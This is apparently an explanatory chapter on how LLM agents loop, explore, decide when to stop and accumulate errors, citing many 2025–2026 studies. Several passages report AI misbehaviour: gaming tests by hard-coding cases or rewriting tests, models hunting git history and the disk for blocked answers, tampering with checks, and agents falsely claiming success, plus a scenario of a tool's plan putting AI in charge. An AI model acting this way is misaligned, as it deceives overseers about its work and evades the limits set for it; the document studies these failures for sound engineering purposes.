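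One explanation is that the models didn't need much help. The commercial agents finished 54% to 66% of cases with a single edit, and Claude Code found the right file over 95% of the time either way. The models might also have seen these public bugs in training. Lin and colleagues checked this with an older open model, which solved 10% of the problems under both sets of rules. But a model that fails so often may not be able to use feedback well.

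Another explanation is that the feedback was poor. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the checks that the agents themselves ran. An agent that misunderstands a bug tends to write a test based on the same misunderstanding. In the study of test failures, by contrast, a failing test existed before the agent started.

*ExecCritic* (2026) supports this explanation. Its researchers first had GPT-5.6 attempt repairs without tests, and then gave it feedback from one of two sources, tests that a model had written or the benchmark's own tests. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

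| Benchmark | No test feedback | Model-written tests | Benchmark's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.6 | 62.3 | 73.4 |

The model's tests captured about half of the possible gain on SWE-bench Verified, but about 6% on SWE-bench Pro. A much smaller model, Qwen-3.5-35B, got worse with feedback from its own tests but improved with feedback from GPT-5.6's tests. A loop therefore helps to the extent that its feedback is true and relevant.

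An agent also helps more when a single answer is likely to be wrong. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, compared single answers with agent runs. The agents often did better where single answers were close to chance, but many did worse where single answers were already fairly good, and some runs used up their budget without answering.

### Exploration and the choice of what to try

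A model that chooses its own steps also has to decide when to look for something new and when to use what it has already found. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 13 models do this. Each model moved around a grid with hidden contents. Some cells contained tasks, which the model could complete only in a certain order, and the aim was to complete a final goal task. The tasks had meaningless labels, so the model couldn't guess the order from general knowledge.

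At every step, the researchers worked out where a sensible agent might go, either to an unvisited cell next to a visited one or to a known task that was ready to complete. A move that brought the agent no closer to any of these targets was an error. It counted as an exploration error if the agent needed to explore, an exploitation error if it needed to use what it knew, and both if either would have been sensible.

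An agent between two equally good targets could wander back and forth forever while always moving towards one of them. To catch this, the researchers kept a score of repetition since the last progress:

*S<sub>t</sub>* = *c<sub>t</sub>* + *e<sub>t</sub>* + *n<sub>t</sub>*

Here *c<sub>t</sub>* is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, *e<sub>t</sub>* counts crossings of the same connection beyond the second, and *n<sub>t</sub>* counts visits to the same cell beyond the second. When several targets were available, a move that raised the score also counted as an error.

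The logarithm of a model's exploration error rate accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success between models, while exploitation errors accounted for 0.6%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the environment partly guarantees this, because an agent can't complete a goal it hasn't found. The result therefore doesn't show that exploitation hardly matters in other kinds of work.

They also gave two models a structured record of what they had already seen and done. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. This suggests that many exploration errors came from losing track of the map rather than from a tendency to avoid exploring. Real tasks also contain clues that the grid lacks. In a version about cooking pasta, meaningful labels raised GPT-4.1's success rate from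 15% to 45% but left Gemini's at 25%.

Less artificial tests suggest the same thing. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) asks agents to find the item a user is referring to. In 70% to 92% of the stronger models' failures, the right item had not turned up. When the right item did turn up, these models chose it 87% to 91% of the time. *SciNav* (2026) attributes 84.2% of an agent's failures on scientific coding tasks to exploration, but it counts any run in which no attempt worked, including runs on problems the model couldn't solve. It describes the sample as 20 tasks, though the percentages fit 19.

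A fixed rule sometimes chooses better than the model. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple scripted strategies beat language models on every task and at every budget. When searching for the highest point on a landscape, models often settled on a nearby peak and spent the rest of their budget around it. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy, simulated laboratory measurements. Three spent most of them retesting candidates they had already tried. On one landscape, another model relied too heavily on single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a basic script.

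These are narrow problems with well-understood strategies, and newer models may do better. But they show that even when a capable agent is available, a workflow makes sense if a programmer already knows a good rule for choosing the next step. Code and a model can also share the choice. When Karim and Keon gave the models a list of untried candidates, the models that had retested too much retested less, and two of them made much better picks on real protein data.

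### Will answer-only systems become agents?

The clerk's chat in the previous section needed only three more lines of code to become an agent. People have argued for years about whether somebody will always write those lines. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for a person to drive. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, Karnofsky expected tools to offer great benefits with much less danger.

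Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will tend to replace such tools with agents. The "want" in the title is a metaphor for pressure from users and competitors. The argument has several premises, and each can be false even if the others are true.

One premise is economic. People want a task done, not just good advice on how to do it, and having a person approve every action slows the work down. If a clerk's checks take three of the four minutes spent on each invoice, even an infinitely fast model can't bring the total below three minutes, while removing the clerk cuts it to one. Gwern adds that the human contribution shrinks as AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human judgement at first added a great deal, but by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

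Speed isn't always worth much, though, and mistakes can be expensive. Suppose the clerk's three minutes cost €1.50 and an overcharge that the model misses costs €330, as with the chairs. Checking pays for itself if the clerk catches more than one such error per 220 invoices. A better model makes fewer errors, so removing the clerk may eventually save money, but a better model doesn't guarantee that. A company could also choose something between advice and full autonomy, such as letting an agent pay invoices below €100 and asking a person about the rest. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow adoption, but expects the pressure to remain.

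Another premise is that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. A learner that chooses its own examples can improve much faster than one given random examples, just as someone guessing a number does best by asking about the middle of the range. In one toy problem that Gwern cites, choosing examples reduces the number needed to reach an error rate *ε* from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*). For an error rate of one in a thousand, 1/*ε* is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is about 7. Gwern extends the argument to systems that choose how long to compute, what to remember and which experiments to run.

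The premise uses "action" to cover very different things, which weakens it. Choosing a training example or spending longer on a hard question doesn't require access to a bank account. A reasoning model makes such choices within a single call, and a person can still read the answer before anything happens. The premise is stronger for skills that involve acting. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks with checkable results. Even then, a company could train a model in a simulator and then use it only for advice.

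Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, which makes it as good as the tool, and it can do better when an action would help. Gwern says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and enough time left to benefit from exploring.

Real agents often don't meet these conditions. In *Proof of Time*, many agents did worse than a single answer from the same model, although the proof allows an agent to answer at once. An agent may have the better option and fail to choose it. The proof also compares only how well the systems perform when they choose well. An agent that can pay invoices has every option that an adviser has, but it can also make expensive mistakes that an adviser can't.

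Finally, the argument depends on competition to turn these advantages into widespread adoption. Even if most people preferred tools, those who used agents would outcompete them. *Aren't AIs just tools?* similarly argues that companies train models to be more agentic because users want it and it is good business. The many agent products now on sale fit this prediction. But Gwern also points readers to a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, which argues that specialised tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. An accounts department, for example, may well prefer a cheap, predictable workflow to an agent that can do a wider range of tasks.

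*Tools want to become agents* describes another route, which doesn't depend on competition. If somebody asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the plan may well be to put the AI in charge, since the AI is one of those resources. A person would still have to accept that plan, and could instead ask for one that people can carry out themselves.

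## Goals, and how a run decides it is finished

An agent that chooses its own steps needs a goal and a way to tell when to stop. In the basic loop, a run ends when the model's response contains no tool request, whether or not the work is done. How much that matters depends on what the person asked for.

### Instructions, goals and completion tests

An instruction specifies an action, such as "email the supplier about the €330 difference", while a goal specifies a result, such as the company paying the right amount for its 40 chairs, but not the actions needed to achieve it. A completion test checks whether the result has been achieved, for example by checking that the invoice total equals the order total.

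An agent can complete an action or pass a test without meeting its goal. It can send the email and never get a reply. It can pass the test by changing the order in the accounting system to €5,130, so that the totals match and the company overpays. It can also meet the goal but fail the test. If a colleague agreed to the higher price and the delivery charge, €5,130 is the right amount even though the order shows €4,800.

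OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends including in the goal a test of whether it has been met. Its main example is to get 95% of a shop's checkout requests below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while the correctness tests keep passing. The goal isn't met if the time only falls from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if the checkout is fast enough but fails the correctness tests. If the benchmark won't run, the agent should report that instead of declaring success. The guide advises against goals like "Make this better" because no particular result would count as finishing.

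### Passing the tests without fixing the code

An agent can pass a precise test without doing what the test was meant to check. In the earlier example, an agent repaired a file called auth.ts until three tests passed. Suppose the code is meant to reject expired logins, and the tests try logins that expired on 1 March, 5 June and 9 August. The intended repair compares the expiry date with today's date. An agent could instead add a line that rejects logins with those three expiry dates. All three tests would pass, but the code would still admit anyone whose login had expired on another day. The agent could also make the tests pass by rewriting them to expect the wrong behaviour.

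Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the tests also supply the reward in training. Training then rewards a shortcut that passes the tests as much as it rewards a real repair.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) measured how often coding models look for such a shortcut. Gui ran each model three times on each of 20 hard problems from three large open-source projects, including Linux. The real fixes were already public, so Gui removed all later versions of the code and blocked the network. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's history for a later fix, then its deleted records, and then the rest of the disk. More models did this on harder problems. Gui thinks they learned it in training environments where the answer was still accessible.

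The study counts attempts rather than successes because there was no answer to find. Gui chose the problems because they were hard enough to provoke this behaviour. The most severe category also includes listing the software installed on the machine. Some of that count may be ordinary debugging, particularly in the task about a program that fails to connect to a library.

Tampering with tests doesn't always help an agent succeed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examined runs by a Qwen model in an environment that its researchers had secured against shortcuts. Runs that tampered with the tests succeeded 47.3% of the time, 12.7 percentage points below the overall rate. One likely reason is that agents resort to tampering on problems they are already failing.

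Tests can also mislead when nobody games them. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 systems programming tasks with both visible and hidden tests. High scores on the visible tests often overstated how well the program met its specification, especially on longer tasks. Some agents exploited the tests deliberately, but more often agents built features that worked separately and failed together.

An agent is less likely to game its task when it has an acceptable way to give up. The benchmark ImpossibleBench contains tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that an option to abort cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a similar option and explicit instructions not to exploit the environment,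 using a wider set of eight environments. Both substantially reduced gaming without eliminating it. OpenAI's guide recommends that a goal specify when the agent should stop and report that it is blocked.

### Five ways a run can end

| What ends the run | What this establishes | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops requesting tools | The model has written a closing message | The work is unfinished, or the message is false |
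| An outside check passes | The result meets a written test | The test doesn't capture the goal |
| A second model approves the work | The record looks convincing to another model | The second model believes a false claim |
| The run reaches a stopping bound | The run has used up its steps, time or money | The bound cuts off good work, or bad work continues until then |
| A person intervenes | Somebody decided to stop it | Nobody is watching |

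Most agent software relies on the model to signal that a run is finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used frameworks and found that 13 normally stop on a signal from the model. Three decide in code, and the documentation was unclear about the last. The researchers picked the frameworks by hand, so this isn't a survey of the whole market. They also read the source code of OpenHands, a framework for coding agents. If its model writes text without requesting a tool, the software records the run as finished, although it has a separate status for runs that are stuck.

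An outside check can overrule the model's decision to stop. In Claude Code, a developer can write a Stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent is about to stop and can send it back to work. A check that can never pass would keep the agent running forever, so Claude Code overrides the hook after it has blocked the agent from stopping eight times in a row without progress, a limit developers can raise. A run can therefore end while the check is still failing.

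When no script can check the work, a second model can judge it, but that model may too easily accept a false claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five models as judges on records of customer-service runs, some of which had ended with such a claim. The judges were scored by AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means telling true successes from false ones perfectly. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept runs that contained confident phrases. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's models may do better.

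Limits that stop a run don't depend on anyone's judgement, but developers often have to set them. In Anthropic's software for building agents, limits on steps and spending are both off by default. If a developer had allowed only two steps with tools in the auth.ts repair, the run would have ended just before the edit. The harness reports a different code when a run hits a limit than when it succeeds, but a program that only checks whether the agent has stopped will treat both the same way.

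A person can also stop a run that passes every check and is still going wrong, provided that they notice in time.

### Goal modes in coding agents

During 2026, the makers of coding agents added modes that keep an agent working after it would normally stop. Developers had already built such loops themselves, and called one version the Ralph loop. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes OpenAI's feature of 30 April as the company's own version of the Ralph loop. The user types "/goal" and an objective, and Codex continues until it evaluates the goal as complete or uses up its token budget.

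When the model stops, Codex's harness checks that the goal is still active, that budget remains, and that no message from the user is waiting. If so, it sends the model a prompt that restates the goal, with an instruction to compare it with concrete evidence, such as test results or changed files. The model can mark the goal complete, but only the user or the system can pause or clear it. If the model responds without requesting a tool, Codex doesn't automatically continue again, which prevents pointless repetition. When the budget runs out, Codex should summarise its progress and any obstacles. OpenAI stresses that this doesn't count as completing the goal.

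OpenAI's guide also says that the model shouldn't mark a goal complete merely because the work is probably done. However, the requirement to audit the evidence is part of the prompt, so the same model that did the work also decides whether the evidence is good enough. Another OpenAI page, *Follow a goal*, says that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition, and tells users to treat the goal as a background task they needn't monitor. Following that advice requires considerably more trust in Codex than the first guide justifies.

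Claude Code uses one model to do the work and another to decide whether it is finished. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the harness sends the goal's completion condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model whenever the main model stops. This second model classifies the condition as met, not yet met, or impossible, and gives a reason. If the condition is not yet met, the main model continues with the reason as guidance. Otherwise, the goal ends.

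The second model has no tools, so it can't open files or rerun tests and can judge only what is already in the conversation. This works well for a condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass", because the conversation includes the test output. It works less well if the agent got that output by weakening the tests, since the second model would have to spot the edit in a long conversation. Anthropic suggests including constraints in the condition, such as leaving other test files unmodified.

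The page also suggests limiting a goal by adding "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. A turn is everything the agent does before it next stops, which can take many steps. The main model reports its progress against this clause and the second model judges it from the conversation, so the clause is weaker than a limit enforced by ordinary code. Claude Code also has some firmer stops. It returns control to the user if the main model answers several times in a row without using a tool, and it clears the goal after errors such as an exhausted credit balance.

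A related command, "/loop", runs a prompt again at intervals, until the user stops it or the model decides that the work is done.

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an essay for software engineers, Osmani (2026) recommends writing down the goal, its scope, the stopping condition, the evidence and the budget before a run starts. The evidence should be independent of the agent. Osmani warns against accepting an agent's summary in place of a review, which is easy to do after a run of several hours.

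### Asking an agent how far it has got

A harness that lets the model decide when to stop relies on the model to judge its progress accurately. Wang and colleagues tested this ability in September 2026. In one example, an agent had to restore a phone's internet connection to at least 200 megabits per second. It measured a speed of 27.5 megabits per second, declared the task done, and the run ended.

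Their main test used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer with tasks such as repairing a phone connection. They added one rule: every message to the customer had to end with a tag for the current stage. There were four tags:

- NEEDS_INFO, while the agent was still gathering information
- READY, when it was about to act but had changed nothing yet
- POST_OBS, when something had changed but work remained
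- COMPLETED, when nothing remained

Before looking at the model's tag, the researchers found the true stage by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the state of the simulated phone and accounts. The task counted as complete when the benchmark's conditions held and, in 20 tasks that required it, the agent had transferred the customer to a person. The environment doesn't show whether an agent still needs information, so the researchers accepted either of the first two tags before the first action.

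Of eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, seven included the tag in at least 93% of the messages that needed one. The other four mostly left it out. These are some of the results for models that usually complied, as percentages of correct reports:

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, strict reading | 65.3 | 28.6 | 40.3 |
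| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrapper removed | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, strict reading | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, wrapper removed | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 |

The older models did well at the start and end of a task but badly in the middle. Most of their mid-task errors named an earlier stage of the task. In the five models that did worst mid-task, only 10% to 18% of the well-formed wrong tags claimed completion too early. But GPT-5.5 was wrong so often that a share in that range would still mean a premature claim at roughly one in ten of its mid-task messages. Accuracy also fell over the mid-task stretch. Claude Sonnet 5 was right at 30.5% of messages in the first fifth and 5.1% in the last.

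GPT-6 Astra has two rows because it wrapped all 1,091 of its replies in JSON, a format for structured data. The strict program that read the tags accepted a tag only at the very end of a reply, so it rejected them all. When the researchers removed the JSON wrapper and ran the same program, it showed that the model had named the right stage at all 726 mid-task messages. The second result is a better measure of whether the model could identify the stage, while the first shows that a harness with a strict reader would have received nothing usable.

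When Astra made an error after completion, it always named an earlier stage. It never reported completion after transferring a customer to a person (18 messages), or before the customer had written something like "fixed" or "thanks" (42 messages). All 65 of its correct reports came from the remaining 75 messages. Astra may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer was satisfied, which is a sensible reading in customer service. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility but can't confirm it, because they detected satisfaction only by keywords.

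#### The scripted test

The researchers had little control over when a report was due in natural conversations, so they also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script stops after the meeting has been moved, so the correct response is to report that work remains.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison were significantly more reliable once the task was finished than before. One scored 97.9% at the end and 2.9% after the first completed action. But the errors differed from those in τ²-bench. Models mostly left the report out or requested the next tool instead, and named the wrong stage much less often. An agent that notifies the participants without first filing a report has broken the rule but arguably kept the task on track.

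Simple remedies didn't solve the problem. Adding the true stage to the context generally did not close the gap, and a reminder at the end raised overall accuracy by at most 9.3 points. Models did far better on an easier task, complying 99.0% of the time when they only had to mark the final reply.

The researchers also raised the rate of false completion reports from 6.2% to 64.4% by removing a tool that the agent still needed and assigning the unfinished step to another system. These changes brought the task no closer to done. Some of the reports may reflect a reasonable view that the agent's own part was over, but a harness that treated them as proof that the whole task was complete would still stop too soon.

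In a further test, agents ran whole tasks under two stopping rules. Agents that had to report a stage had a completion rate 13.0 percentage points lower than those that could stop by making no tool request. A missing tag ended 22.7% of the runs in the reporting group, while a premature claim of completion ended 1.6%. Under the other rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted.

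#### Limits of the study

The researchers invented the stage tag as an extra duty, so a wrong tag isn't the same as a wrong decision to stop. The results also don't show that wrong tags caused tasks to fail. GPT-5.5 completed one task after mislabelling both of its mid-task reports.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. GPT-6 Astra ran at the lowest reasoning effort its provider allows and usually produced no reasoning. Claude Opus 5, with reasoning off, reported completion correctly at 63.6% of finished telecom checkpoints but 98.8% of finished checkpoints in StageIF. The researchers therefore don't rank the models. They also can't say why accuracy drops mid-task, because the stage, conversation length and available actions all change together.

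### Loops that never end

Some runs have the opposite problem and don't stop at all. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions, or keeps adding to stored data, without an effective limit to stop it. The path might run through model calls, tools or several agents that pass work to each other.

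One of their examples comes from a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for developers. In simplified form, the code does this:

```
repeat forever:
    response = call the model with messages
    if response has no tool request and no text:
        add "Respond with a real output." to messages
    else:
        return response
```

This loop normally ends after one call. But if the model keeps returning empty responses, the program keeps calling it, and each request is longer and more expensive than the last. Only the model's output can end the loop. Changing the first line to "repeat at most five times" would fix the fault.

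A step limit doesn't bound the whole run if it applies only to each attempt. For example, an agent may be limited to ten steps, but if the code around it restarts the agent whenever a checker rejects the result, the number of attempts is still unlimited.

Hou and colleagues built a program that looks for such faults by reading source code without running it. In 6,549 agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, it found 340 suspicious loops, which a language model narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers checked each one by hand and, after discussing the few cases they disagreed on, confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The most common type, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. Another 16 involved repeated tool requests, and 14 involved agents that could go on talking to each other.

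The study's figure of 47 out of 6,549, or 0.7%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of all agents with this fault. The study covered only public Python projects that had at least one GitHub star and used one of eight frameworks, so it provides little evidence about commercial products. The program also misses faults. The researchers found seven more failures by checking alerts from two other methods, but they ran those methods only on the 264 projects where their own program had already found something suspicious, not on the other 6,285.

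Even a complete count of faulty projects wouldn't show how often runs get stuck, because the researchers confirmed only that the code allows an endless loop, not that one had occurred. The NVIDIA template might handle a million requests without a long series of empty responses. An agent with good limits can still waste its whole budget retrying the same failed idea, but the study leaves out this kind of loop because it isn't visible in the code.

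### Does the model know when it is done?

Agents often report success when they have failed. In Advani's study, 45% of failed runs on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks ended with a false claim of success, such as reporting a refund that wasn't in the database. The share was only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though telecom tasks differ in other ways too. Across all 9,876 runs, successful and failed, about 6% ended with a false claim.

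Some recent agents judge their own success much better. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compared the claims of agents that control robots with an independent check. With the model Astra, 54 of 55 claims of success were correct. For two agents that used Claude Opus, the figures were 36 of 37 and 30 of 34. Most attempts that ended without a claim had hit a budget limit, so they are not evidence of how well the model judges its success.

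Other agents finish a task but don't report that it is done. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models in simulated physical environments. One open model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, where it mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake in only four episodes.

Models therefore don't judge reliably enough when they are done for a stopping rule to depend on that judgment alone, although it is becoming more accurate for some models and tasks. A claim of completion is useful evidence, but its reliability can change with the setting, as it did for Claude Opus 5. Even a correct claim may show only that the run passed its completion test. For example, an agent can be right that the invoice and the order now match when the company is still about to pay too much for its chairs. Where software can check the result directly,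 it makes sense to run that check when the model claims to be done, with a limit counted in code in case it never does. If no script can check the work, a person still has to look at the result.

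## How errors build up over many steps

The longer a run lasts, the more chances an agent has to make a mistake before it stops. A common argument puts this into a formula. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a run succeeds only if all *n* of its steps do, then the run succeeds with probability

*p*<sup>*n*</sup>

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.37, or 37%, of its 100-step runs. At 99.9% per step, it would complete 0.999<sup>100</sup> = 0.90, or 90%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive models write one token at a time.)

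The same formula also gives grounds for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps *H* at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a run of 69 steps about half the time. At the same success rate, 99.5% accuracy allows 138 steps and 99.75% allows 277. Each gain in accuracy doubles the length of the run, even though the second gain is half the size of the first. Progress on single steps can therefore seem to level off while the length of run an agent can complete grows exponentially.

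### Testing the premises

Both readings assume that every step has to succeed, all steps are equally hard, errors are independent, and nothing repairs them. In real runs, all four assumptions are usually false, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction.

Agents take many unnecessary steps, such as opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant. If only 20 of the 100 steps have to go right, an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 37% if all 100 have to go right.

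For the same average accuracy, a run is less likely to succeed when some steps are harder than others. Suppose 98 steps never fail and the other two succeed half the time. The average accuracy is still 99%, but only a quarter of runs succeed. An agent checking the supplier's invoice will almost always manage to open it, but may well misjudge whether the unexplained €90 is a fair delivery charge. Its average accuracy over all steps is therefore a poor guide to how often it gets the payment right.

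Errors also tend to cluster. If the agent misreads the unit price early, every later comparison uses the wrong figure. In the extreme case, one run in 100 starts from a misreading and gets every step wrong, while the other 99 are perfect. Accuracy per step is again 99%, and 99% of runs succeed.

Repair usually matters most. If an agent catches and repairs 90% of its errors, an error rate of 1% per step leaves 0.1% unrepaired, which turns *p* = 0.99 into 0.999. In general, if a share *r* of errors gets repaired, the error rate that remains is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). For an agent with 99% accuracy per step:

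| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The coding agent was doing this kind of repair when it ran its tests again after editing auth.ts. If one test had still failed, the agent would have needed a few more steps to fix the mistake, but the whole run would not have failed.

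A 90% repair rate is hard to achieve, though. The check has to detect the error, and Lin and colleagues found that most of the failed repairs by commercial coding agents had passed the agents' own checks. Checks can also introduce errors. If a checker catches 90% of errors but also spoils one correct step in 200, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error falls from 90% to about 55%. Some steps also can't be undone even if the check detects the error, such as a payment to the wrong bank account.

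### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant as a task gets longer. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each round, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

When the seven models answered without written reasoning, all but the two smallest were almost perfect in the first round. But within 15 rounds, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per round, the share of runs without a mistake would have taken 69 rounds to fall below half.

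Accuracy per round fell as the runs went on. The researchers considered two possible causes, the growing length of the context and the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, they edited the model's earlier answers in the context so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy in round 100.

Both causes mattered. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower in round 100 than in round 1, although models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It likely happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a probable continuation.

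If accuracy falls even after a flawless record, *p*<sup>*n*</sup> overestimates the chance that a long run stays flawless. Self-conditioning starts only after a mistake, when the run has already failed by the formula's strict standard. It matters for agents that can repair their work, because one mistake makes them more likely to make another.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy in round 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that didn't reason, deleting the earlier rounds helped, but telling them to check their own answers helped only partly.

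Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in one call with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, none of the models managed more than six, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5 was equally accurate on every addition, it made about one error in 10,000 additions.

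These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task. A model can add numbers in any order, or in groups, while an agent often has to see the result of one action before it can choose the next. However, the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including ALFWorld and WebShop, the household and shopping tasks used to test ReAct.

### Sixteen steps along a hidden chain

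*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a much faster collapse, but in older and weaker models: three proprietary ones (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and six open ones, ranging from a tiny Llama model to DeepSeek-V3. The scores are therefore poor evidence about the best agents of late 2026, though the comparisons between conditions are more useful.

In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each point to find out where to go next. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

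| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 |

Mittal concludes that success follows *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, which fitted better than two alternative curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But the formula fits this table badly. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time over 8 steps, so constant accuracy per step would give 0.87², or 76%, over 16 steps, but the actual figure was 13%. All the scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 attempts, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

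In three other tasks, which didn't need a search, the model kept track of account balances, followed a variable through a series of changes, or applied edits to a short string. Mittal gave each model the same instructions either one at a time over many exchanges or all together in a single prompt. Models succeeded less often with the single prompt, but success declined at about the same rate in both formats as the number of operations grew. Each time that number doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.40 with the single prompt and 0.44 with separate exchanges, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

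So errors build up in a single call that has to carry out 32 dependent operations, just as they do in an agent loop.

In a third condition, the instructions came one at a time but the model saw a shortened history. Success fell faster, by 0.69 per doubling. Mittal infers that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, causes the decline. The experiment doesn't establish this, because shortening the history also removed some of the model's own earlier work, which it may have needed. Deleting the history helped in the adding task, but there a model needed little beyond the dictionary and the latest total.

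Mittal also reports that the hazard rises during a run. Hazard is the chance that a run fails at the next moment, given that it hasn't failed yet. Mittal bases this on average accuracy per step, which fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But that average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and Mittal found that these rarely recovered. Average accuracy would therefore fall as more runs went wrong, even if the hazard stayed constant.

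From an average reliability of 0.61 per step, the paper projects a success rate of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100, but the formula gives 2% at 8 steps and practically nothing at 100. The projections could make sense if Mittal averaged separate curves for different models and tasks, since a few nearly perfect combinations would keep the average up even at 100 steps.

### Measuring length in human time

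Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, because one agent may do in a single step what another does in five. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure based on this length, called the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

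METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of the agent's success against the logarithm of human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

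The number is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people start without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new contractor about two hours, and somebody who knows the project would probably need less. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand agents could each do one.

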